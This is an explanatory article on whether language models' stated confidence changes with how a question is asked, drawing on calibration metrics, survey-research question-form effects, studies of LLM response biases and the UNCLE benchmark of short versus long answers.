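# Does an AI system's stated confidence depend on how the question is asked?

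## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They answer factual questions in the same fluent tone whether or not the answer is right, but a user who cannot check an answer can ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct. The model's reply is its stated confidence, which can be a number, a label such as "fairly sure", or a hedge inside a sentence.

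A user can ask an AI system, "In what year did the Suez Canal open? Give your answer and a percentage." If the reply is "1869, 95%", the stated confidence is 95%. Asking about one fact and requiring a short, fixed form of reply is called terse elicitation. The user can also type "Tell me about the Suez Canal" and get six paragraphs that include the opening date. This is discursive elicitation, and the reader has to infer the model's certainty about the date from the prose. (The term also covers reasoning that the model writes out before it gives a rating.) If the text reads "opened around 1869, I believe", the hedge is the stated confidence, but someone still has to decide what number it stands for. A reader will probably take an unhedged "opened in 1869" as certain, but it is not clear that it amounts to 100%, since encyclopedia articles rarely hedge either.

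If the model reports near certainty in 1869 under one request and doubt under the other, the difference is a question-form effect. It comes from the form of the question, since the canal's history is the same under both requests.

Researchers began asking models for their confidence in 2022. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 extra training on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence level based on its success rate at that type of problem. The confidence levels GPT-3 then gave roughly matched its accuracy on types of arithmetic outside the training set. Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. They mostly measured confidence from output probabilities,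 and said they would eventually like to train models to express well-matched confidence in long conversational answers. By 2023, chat models would give their confidence as a percentage without special training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the percentages from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude usually tracked accuracy better than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. But Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the models they tested, including GPT-4, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and were right much less often than that. All of these models are now obsolete, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small recent instruction-trained models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, still give near-maximum confidence more than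 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### Three sources of a confidence score

Asking a model for a percentage is only one way to get a confidence score. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate three methods with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. An analyst can ask the model how confident it is and get a figure such as 75%. The analyst can instead ask the model 100 times who directed the film, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count the replies. If 95 of them name Fincher, confidence is about 95%. The third method is to present the claim, ask "True or False?", and look up the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups 27 methods the same way. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement between answers, and four ask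 the model how confident it is.

At every step, a model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and these probabilities can be used to measure its confidence in an answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes their geometric mean over the tokens of an answer, so that a long answer does not score lower just for being long. But token probabilities apply to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. As Lin and colleagues point out, a claim that can be phrased in many ways can have a low probability in each phrasing. A false claim can also have a high probability if each word follows naturally from the one before, as in Xiong and colleagues' example of a sentence claiming that chocolate milk comes from brown cows.

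Kadavath and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true, and taking the probability it assigned to "True", which they called P(True). The meaning of a score still depends on what the model is judging, since 70% for a page of working is a different claim from 70% for a single date. The prompts in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for both P(True) and stated confidence, present the model's full response rather than the short answer extracted from it.

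Token probability also depends on phrasing, so it is not a neutral baseline. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The answers' average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Most of the effect on how well token probability ranked the answers came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and hardly any came from the request for a probability.

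Sampling agreement is the simplest to compute. Xiong and colleagues define it as the number of sampled answers that match the original answer, divided by the number of samples. It needs no access to the model's internals, although ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. It measures how consistent the answers are, which can differ from how accurate they are. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample and get a perfect score. A model asked to name any prime number below 208, one of the questions Lin and colleagues used, could give a different correct answer each time and score close to zero.

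Stated confidence is the only one of these scores that the model reports to the user. When a model writes "95%", it makes a claim about its own answer, and that claim can conflict with the rest of its behaviour. Token probabilities and agreement counts are measurements that an outsider makes. They can be poor guides to whether an answer is right, but they cannot be insincere because they are not claims. P(True) is harder to classify because the model is asked about its answer, but the score comes from the probabilities behind the reply and the user never sees it.

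### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, the probability of being correct, given confidence p, should equal p for every p between 0 and 1.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and computes

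ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is a perfect score. ECEs from different papers are not strictly comparable because papers calculate them differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, and Tian and colleagues square the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

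Scoring labels and hedges also requires choosing a number for each phrase. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 pick from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and converted them to probabilities in two ways. GPT-4's ECE on science exam questions was 0.148 with values from a survey of 123 people, but 0.028 with values fitted to how often it was right when it used each phrase, so much of the apparent miscalibration came from the conversion. This problem affects discursive elicitation more than terse elicitation, because a long answer seldom contains a percentage.

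Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low confidence is overall. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the experiment by Kim and Kang, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probability scored 0.57 when read after the bare question and 0.76 when read after the original prompt, so it discriminated worse than stated confidence in the first case and better in the second.

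The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, and a high value is good. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, so it depends on the questions and the answers but not on the stated confidence.

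An invented example shows how these measures disagree. Three models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right, so the base rate of correct answers is 60%. The first model states 60% every time. The second states 90% on five answers, all of them right, and 70% on the other five, only one of which is right. The third states 95% every time.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
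|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on five, 70% on five | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 95% on all ten | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.36 |

The model that always states 60% has one bin, with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.6, so its ECE is zero. All 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Each right answer adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 0.96 + 1.44 = 2.40, and the average is 0.24. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

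The model that uses 90% and 70% has an ECE of 0.5 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.7| = 0.30, which looks bad. But its five right answers at 90% each rank above all four wrong ones, which gives 20 points, and its right answer at 70% ties with all four, which gives 2 more at half a point each. Its AUROC is therefore 22/24, or 0.92. Its reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.13 and its resolution is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.16. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.13 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.21, which is better than the perfectly calibrated model's.

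The example also shows why a mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy matters less than it seems to. Zhu and Ebert, who write about checking weather forecasts, note that reliability can always be corrected statistically after the fact, while resolution cannot. Anyone who knows how often this model is right at each confidence level can read its "90%" as 100% and its "70%" as 20%, which lowers the Brier score to 0.08. The gain would be smaller on new questions, since ten answers are far too few to fit a correction. If a model always says 60%, reinterpreting that number gives the user no more information.

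Something close to this happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared confidence signals on 842 questions put to Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models stated their confidence using five labels, which were converted to probabilities and recalibrated. The resulting probabilities had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The recalibration probably explains much of stated confidence's low ECE. The same models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 raw replies were 90 or higher.

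A good AUROC is not conclusive either. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A score based only on the question's difficulty reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Accuracy, consistency and sincerity

All of these scores measure whether confidence is accurate, and they need an answer key. An analyst can check whether confidence is consistent across forms of a question without an answer key, by comparing the model's reports with one another. Xia and colleagues found that measures of this consistency were largely independent of the usual accuracy scores. Sincerity is a third property, which depends on whether the report matches what the model believes, if it has beliefs.

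Discussions of "honest" models often treat good calibration as honesty. Lin and colleagues noted early on that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Keeling and Street similarly distinguish measuring a model's degree of belief from merely eliciting numbers with useful properties. Such numbers can be enough for an engineer filtering out bad answers, but checking for dishonesty requires measuring the model's degree of belief, and Keeling and Street leave open whether there is one to measure.

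Suppose a model gives 95% for 1869 in the terse form and writes "possibly around 1869" in the long answer. An auditor who compares the model's words with some other sign of its belief could judge it honest or dishonest depending on which form the auditor used. The mismatch might be a misreport, or it might be an effect of the question's form, with no settled belief behind it. The second explanation is a real possibility at least for small models, since Ghosh and colleagues found that ratings in three reply formats were barely correlated. So before asking whether a report is sincere, it makes sense to ask whether it reflects a stable belief, meaning that the report stays consistent across question forms, responds to content and predicts other behaviour. Consistency across forms is not enough by itself, since a model that answers 95% to everything would also be consistent.

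## What survey research says about the form of a question

Since the 1920s, survey researchers have studied how the form of a question affects the answers. Their main tool is the split ballot, in which they randomly divide a sample of people in half, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, if the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the form of the question is responsible. The same logic applies to a language model that reports 95% confidence in a short reply and hedges in a long one, so the effects known from people are a good place to start looking for an explanation.

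### Question-form effects in people

A closed question comes with a list of answers, and an open question lets people use their own words. In the 1940s two divisions of the US Bureau of Intelligence disagreed over which to use. In *Survey Research*, a review of the field, Krosnick (1999) recounts that closed questions won because the data seemed equally good and open questions cost more. But later studies found that people tend to pick from the list even when the best answer is missing from it and they are free to offer their own.

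*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) shows that people can have mixed views on an issue and still choose one side when asked a closed question. In a 1987 survey, interviewers asked a US national sample three closed policy questions, such as whether the government should guarantee everyone a good standard of living. Half of the sample had to talk about each issue before answering. Over two interviews a month apart, about 75% of this group gave some sign of being in two minds, such as making points on both sides, but they chose one side in nearly all of their closed answers.

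Offering a "don't know" option also changes the results. One version of the 1987 survey had an explicit "no interest" option and the other did not. Among the people who knew least about politics, 38% gave no opinion when they had the option and 4% when they did not. Among the best informed, the figures were 16% and 3%. The versions also differed in whether people discussed the issue first, so the option may not explain the whole gap. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose 1981 experiments Krosnick reviews, found that people will give opinions on obscure or even fictitious subjects, but much less often when they are offered "no opinion". Offering the option does not make the remaining answers more reliable. When interviewers press people who said "no opinion" to answer anyway, they get meaningful views, so some people who say "don't know" apparently do have something to report.

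People also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which researchers call acquiescence. Across ten studies in Krosnick's review, an average of 52% agreed with an assertion but 42% disagreed with its opposite, although the two replies express the same view. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10%. The question "Are you confident that the canal opened in 1869?" invites such agreement, probably more than "How likely is it that the canal opened in 1869?" does.

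The order of questions can matter even more. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. That share was 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured.

The order of the options has a less uniform effect. Krosnick found that it depends on whether the question is written or spoken. In every written study with an order effect, people favoured options near the top of the list, while in nearly all the spoken ones they favoured the last options they heard. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, had tested a psychological explanation with a split ballot in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large US survey. The explanation is that readers start at the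 top, find a reason to accept an early option and tire before the end, whereas listeners have the last options freshest in memory.

Krosnick extends this idea to many other effects. Answering well takes four steps: interpreting the question, searching memory, combining what is recalled into a judgment, and fitting the judgment to the available replies. People who lack the ability or motivation do these steps less thoroughly and settle for an acceptable answer, which he calls satisficing. They may agree with an assertion because reasons to agree come to mind first. When they have to rate many things on one scale, they may give them all the same rating. This resembles the near-constant ratings of 90 or more that many language models give, although the cause may differ.

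### Why one person gives different answers

People change their answers even when the question stays the same. In the 1980 National Election Study, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions six months apart. Zaller and Feldman report that only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey respondents have no real opinion on the issues they are asked about and politely pick an option almost at random. He called the result a non-attitude. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have stable attitudes but report them with error, because survey questions are worded vaguely. Zaller and Feldman's *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), an early draft of their theory, summarizes the disagreement as being about whether the vagueness is in people's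 minds or in the questions.

Zaller and Feldman rejected the assumption that a person normally has a single attitude to report. Their unit is the consideration, which they define as a reason for favouring one side of an issue. Their theory has three axioms:

- Ambivalence: most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- Response: people answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment.
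- Accessibility: which considerations come to mind is partly random, and recently used ones are somewhat more likely to do so.

The three accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Same question repeated | Question reworded or moved |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes (Converse) | People with a real attitude repeat themselves, and the rest answer almost at random | People with a real attitude should not move |
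| Fixed attitude reported with error (Achen) | Answers scatter around the attitude | Clearer wording reduces the scatter, but the average should hold if the meaning does |
| Considerations (Zaller and Feldman) | Answers scatter around the balance of considerations | The average moves towards whatever the new form brings to mind, most of all in ambivalent people |

Asking the same question twice is not enough to distinguish the last two accounts. Suppose that 80% of a person's considerations on an issue are liberal and 20% are conservative, and that the person answers from whichever one comes to mind. The chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Someone with a fixed liberal attitude who misreports it one time in five would repeat an answer just as often. If the person instead draws three considerations and goes with the majority, the chance of a liberal answer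 rises to about 0.90 and the chance of repeating an answer to about 0.81. The theory that people answer from a sample of considerations therefore predicts that people with more considerations to draw on will be more consistent, and later studies found that people who know more about politics are.

Rewording and reordering questions are better tests of these explanations. Random error cannot move an average from 37% to 73%, and non-attitudes do not explain the jump well, since form effects also occur among sophisticated people. The best evidence for the considerations account is a 1989 study by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, which Zaller and Feldman cite. Earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue that mattered to them, but did not shift other people's answers.

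In the 1987 survey, one teacher emphatically favoured more government spending in May, citing a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. This was common in the sample, and the consistency of a person's remarks within one interview barely predicted whether their answer would change by the next. Consistency did predict stability when the researchers counted remarks from both interviews. In the version where people explained an answer they had just given, those whose remarks all favoured one side repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time. Those with evenly balanced remarks repeated it 50% to 59% of the time, though there were only 7 to 11 such people per question. If anything similar holds for language models, a confident tone in one long answer is weak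 evidence that the next answer will agree with it.

If answers come from a small sample of considerations, making people think first should produce a larger sample and steadier answers, but this prediction failed. Among the least informed, the correlation between answers in May and June on aid to black Americans was 0.79 without prior discussion and 0.53 with it. The comparison was flawed, because the "no interest" option had removed many uncertain people from the group that had no prior discussion. But experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues also found that asking people to explain an attitude made their reports less reliable, perhaps because the reasons that are easy to put into words are a biased sample of what influences them. Zaller later wrote that the fuller model in his 1992 book overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

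*How We Do Things with Surveys* disputes a premise all these accounts share, that respondents are trying to report what is in their heads. People also use answers to show loyalty to a party, annoy a researcher or present themselves as good citizens. The standard example is that more people say they voted than did. Krosnick notes that researchers did not reduce these false claims by trying to make people comfortable about admitting they had not voted, but did reduce them by warning people about memory mix-ups. Many of the people making false claims were habitual voters who had missed one election, so they may have misremembered, or they may have been describing the kind of citizen they are. A false report can therefore have several causes. Researchers who assumed people were lying to look good were at least partly wrong, and someone auditing a language model's honesty could easily make the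 same mistake of assuming that a false report is deliberate.

### Format dependence in human confidence

The form of a question also has a large effect on people's stated confidence about facts, which, unlike opinions, can be checked against a right answer. A researcher can ask for the probability that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, or for a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains the population. Both express the same uncertainty, but Peter Juslin and colleagues reported in 1999 that people are often fairly well calibrated when they give probabilities and extremely overconfident when they produce ranges. They called this format dependence. Haran, in a dissertation on the subject, writes that ranges people are 90% sure of typically contain the right answer about 50% of the time.

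This comparison was not quite fair, because a question about "more than 10 million" concerns one end of the distribution, while a range has two ends. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, removed this difference. Twenty students produced ranges for the populations of countries drawn at random from a list of 188. Each student produced 40 ranges at 50% confidence, 40 at 75% and 40 at 100%. Twenty other students each received the 120 ranges of one student in the first group and judged the probability that each range contained the true population. They then produced their own ranges for the same countries.

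Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the share of ranges that contain the true value. Students who judged ranges were overconfident by about 0.1. Students who produced ranges were significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004), although both groups dealt with the same ranges. When the students who had judged ranges then produced some, they became about as overconfident as the group that had produced them first. So the difference is not due to one group being more cautious or better informed.

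Hansson and colleagues explain this without assuming any bias in how people think. A person asked about Burma's population recalls a few Asian countries whose populations they know and treats them as representative of the rest. The person judges a given range by the share of recalled populations that fall inside it, but produces a range from the spread of those populations. With a small sample, the share is a nearly unbiased estimate but the spread is too narrow.

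The effect can be large. Suppose someone recalls three countries and gives their lowest and highest populations as a 100% range. The target country's population can be below all three, above all three, or in either of the two gaps between them. If these four positions are equally likely, the range contains the true value half of the time. With n recalled countries the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is only 75% for seven. The simulation by Hansson and colleagues also gave about one half for three countries. With four recalled countries, ranges at 50% confidence contain only 39% of true values when the sample happens to be centred correctly, and 34% when the simulation allows for the centre being off.

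Suppose a second person independently recalls three countries and then judges the 100% range. On average, half of those countries will fall inside it, so this person says about 50% and is right. The explanation requires the second sample to be at least partly new. If both people recalled the same three countries, the second person would say 100% and format dependence would disappear. Hansson and colleagues suggest that overlap between the samples is why the judges in their experiment were still somewhat overconfident when the model predicted almost no overconfidence.

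The experiment was small and covered one topic, but the sampling idea is still in use. *The samplr package*, a software tool for modelling human judgment, generates confidence ranges from a fixed number of mental samples. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* found that people's estimates differed from one another much more than their stated uncertainty implied. Haran showed people the whole range of possible values divided into intervals and asked them for the probability of each, which reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

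The same people with the same knowledge can be badly or only slightly overconfident, depending on the kind of answer they have to give. Because of this format dependence, a finding that people are overconfident is incomplete unless it includes the form of the question. The same applies to a finding that a language model is overconfident.

### Which premises hold for language models

Each of these explanations depends on premises about human minds, and some of those premises don't hold for language models.

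The idea of conflicting considerations applies fairly well to AI models. A model's training text contains conflicting claims about many subjects, and its answers to a repeated question often differ. Accessibility also has a counterpart, since earlier text in a conversation affects how probable each reply is, as Kim and Kang's experiment showed. But in people, accessibility also depends on recent experiences outside the conversation, such as something they read last week. A model in a new conversation has no such experiences to draw on, unless the product stores notes about the user.

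The randomness in people's answers comes from what they happen to remember, while the randomness in a model's answers comes from software picking each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Two contradictory replies from a model can therefore come from the same probabilities, whereas a person who contradicts an earlier interview may have changed their mind in between. An analyst can switch off the model's random word choice or read the probabilities directly.

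Satisficing applies least well to AI models. A model does not get tired near the end of a questionnaire or stop reading a list early to save effort, so fatigue cannot be the reason when a model favours the first option or repeats one number. Politeness is a more plausible explanation, because models learn from text by polite people and developers then train them on human ratings of their replies.

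It is an open question whether the sampling account of ranges applies to AI models, but it is easy to test. An analyst can ask a model for a 90% range for the population of Burma, then ask in a new conversation for the probability that the population lies in that range. If the model gives about 90% again, the two forms agree, and any overconfidence must have another cause. If it gives 50%, its stated confidence depends on the format, as people's does, though not necessarily for the same reason.

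### Survey biases in language models

Several studies have tested whether language models show human response biases. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took questions from a US opinion panel and changed them in five ways known to shift human answers, including adding "wouldn't you agree", reversing the options and adding a "don't know" option. They also made three changes that people ignore, such as typos and swapped letters. They asked nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families 2,578 pairs of questions and drew 50 answers to each version.

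No model followed the human pattern on all five biases, and every model reacted significantly to the harmless changes. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters came closest to human behaviour, but its answers still shifted with typos for three of the five types of question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its replies, made the models react less to the changes that sway people and more to the typos.

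The most informative result is that Tjuatja and colleagues did not find uncertain models more likely to shift. They measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly its 50 answers were spread over the options. In people, question order sways those who are ambivalent, which is the best evidence for the considerations account. So even where one of these models moved in the human direction, the human explanation probably does not apply. However, the researchers tested whether the average change over all questions differed from zero. Large shifts in opposite directions could cancel out, so a model without a significant bias is not necessarily stable.

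Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter. All the models were biased toward the letter "A", most strongly those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias persisted when the researchers moved the option labeled "A" to other positions, so it differs from the human preference for the top of a list. Once they averaged over all orders of the answers, the base models (those without further training to follow instructions) gave nearly equal probability to every answer. This was true both for the question about sex, where the population splits almost evenly, and for the question about having given birth in the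 past year, where most people answer no.

That result doesn't show that models answer factual questions the same way. A language model has no sex and has not given birth, so it has no such facts to report, and an even spread may be what remains when only the format of the question influences the answer. Questions about the Suez Canal do have answers, and a model that has learned the date will not spread its probability evenly over four possible years. The study does show that an apparent opinion can be mostly a tendency to pick a particular letter, and a multiple-choice confidence scale from A to E has the same problem.

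In the newest of these studies, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on nine tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of each question offered two options, for example "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. Each required a one-word reply.

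In English, Braun found that the models were biased towards "no", although he had expected them to say "yes" too often. They answered "no" to a yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent second option when given two options. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 and answered "no" 2,145 times. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

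However, the direction of the bias depends on the comparison. The neutral version always listed the option that later corresponded to "yes" first. If the models favour first options, as earlier ones favoured "A", the neutral version overstates support for that option, and any yes/no version will then seem to produce too many noes. Survey researchers usually avoid this problem by pairing a statement with its reversal. If a model answers by content alone, its "yes" replies to "do you agree?" and to "do you disagree?" should add up to the number of questions, and a surplus means that it said yes to both more often than it said no to both. The English counts in Braun's study allow this check:

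| Model | First option, neutral version | "Yes" to "do you agree?" | "Yes" to "do you disagree?" | Surplus of "yes", as % of 3,394 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 2,004 | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 2,660 | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,789 | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 3,125 | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,918 | −2 |

On this measure, four of the five models answer "yes" too often. In the seven comparable human studies, 22% agreed with both statements and 10% disagreed with both, a surplus of 12 points. The models' surplus does not prove that they acquiesce, because they may also have handled the word "disagree" badly. But it does mean that Braun's data don't establish a general preference for "no", though they do show that the wording changed the answers a great deal.

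All these models are now outdated, and current ones may not have biases of the same size or direction. Results already differed between model generations. Braun points out that the earlier study, on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, found no consistent pattern for acquiescence.

### Survey methods that transfer

The methods of survey research apply to AI models better than the biases it has found in people do, and some of these methods work better on models than on people. People remember a question they have just answered, so researchers usually give the other version to a different group and learn only how the groups differ. An analyst can ask the same model both versions in separate conversations, as many times as needed. If the model and its settings stay fixed, differences between the answers cannot come from learning or any other change in the model between answers.

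Unlike answers from fifty people, fifty answers from one model show only how that model's replies vary. Drawing more of them provides no evidence about other models. The spread of a model's answers also differs from the spread of opinion in a country. If 73% of people favour admitting foreign reporters, most of them may hold that view firmly, whereas a model that favours it in 73% of samples is a single respondent giving different answers.

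For the Suez Canal example, an analyst could start by repeating the same terse question in new conversations to see how much the stated confidence varies. Adding a few harmless typos, as Tjuatja and colleagues did, gives a second baseline. If a typo lowers confidence from 95% to 80%, the same drop between a terse and a long answer is no reason to suspect that long answers in particular lower confidence. If the reply is a choice among labels, the analyst should also vary the labels' order and letters.

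An analyst can also check a model's stated confidence by reversing the question. The probability that 1869 is right and the probability that it is wrong should add up to 100%, so if a model gives 90% for each when asked separately, neither number can be trusted. If a model gives nearly the same number for every answer, asking it to rank answers may work better than asking it to rate them. Krosnick reports that rankings yield better data than ratings in people, mainly because some people give every item the same rating. An analyst could show a model two of its answers and ask which is more likely to be correct. This cannot measure calibration, but it can show whether the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones when its percentages do not.

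In a 1997 study that Krosnick cites, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad showed that interviewers get more valid answers when they are allowed to explain what a question means. When asking a model for its confidence, the equivalent is to tell the model whether the percentage is for the date, the paragraph or the whole answer. Otherwise, two forms of a question may get different percentages because the percentages refer to different things, and that difference would not be an effect of the question's form.

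None of these methods identifies which form of a question reveals what the respondent really thinks. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* discusses this problem for the reporters experiment, in which support was roughly twice as high after the question about American reporters. Most observers would probably prefer the higher figure, because that question order prompts respondents to consider fairness between countries. But a question that raised more relevant points might be better still, and there is no obvious place to stop. Averaging over forms does not solve the problem, because the average equals the true attitude only if a true attitude exists and the errors from different forms cancel out. With factual questions, an analyst has an answer key and can choose the form with the best calibration or discrimination. That is a good reason to rely on the numbers from that form, but it does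 not make them the model's belief.

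## One fact asked alone and inside a long answer

The most direct way to compare a model's confidence in short and long answers is to ask for the same fact in both. A request like "Tell me about the Suez Canal" is hard to use for this, because the reply may leave out the fact being tested, such as the canal's opening date. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by listing the facts each long answer must cover. One question asks for a paragraph about the film *V for Vendetta* that gives its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short questions ask for the same facts one at a time.

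The benchmark has 3,932 long questions about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and more than 20,000 matching short ones. The correct answers come from Wikidata, a public database. The prompts for both forms included an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model was unsure of. GPT-4o then marked each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. In a human check of 100 samples, its error rate was 5% on long answers and 3% on short ones.

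Yang and colleagues also had to sort facts into known and unknown for each model, since a model should hedge only about the unknown ones. They asked every short question five times, with random word choice switched on, and counted a fact as known if at least one answer was right. This standard is generous, because a model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting it right at least once in five tries. The test will usually count that fact as known and treat a hedge about it as a mistake, even though being wrong 80% of the time is a good reason to hedge.

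### How often models admit ignorance

The ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, almost never hedged when they should have. This table gives the percentage of unknown facts on which each one expressed uncertainty:

| Model | Asked alone | In a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4 | 3.11 | 6.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.90 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.42 | 1.12 |
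| Llama 3 70B | 1.86 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.41 | 1.87 |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.05 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.75 | 2.78 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models hedge more in short answers than in long ones, but this is true of only seven of these models. Qwen2 7B shows practically no difference, and the two OpenAI models hedge more in long answers, with GPT-4 admitting ignorance about twice as often in paragraphs. Longer answers therefore don't consistently reduce hedging, at least for models of this generation. The differences are also small compared with how often the models fail to express doubt at all. Even in paragraphs, GPT-4 gave no sign of doubt on 94% of the facts it didn't know.

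Hedges in paragraphs were more likely than hedges in short answers to concern facts unknown to the model. For Llama 3 70B, 40% of hedges in paragraphs concerned unknown facts, compared with 25% in short answers. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern. For the other, Llama 3 8B, the two figures were nearly equal.

One detail of the scoring probably makes the long answers look less cautious than they were. GPT-4o was instructed to mark a fact missing from the paragraph as a definite wrong answer. A model that left out the film's set designer because it was unsure got the same mark as a model that confidently named the wrong person. People often leave out details they doubt when they write, and a careful model might do the same in a long answer, but it can't when the question asks only for that one fact.

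### Agreement between models that rarely hedge

Yang and colleagues also compared the two forms fact by fact for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama was certain both when asked alone and in the paragraph on 91.8% of facts, and Mistral on 84.5%.

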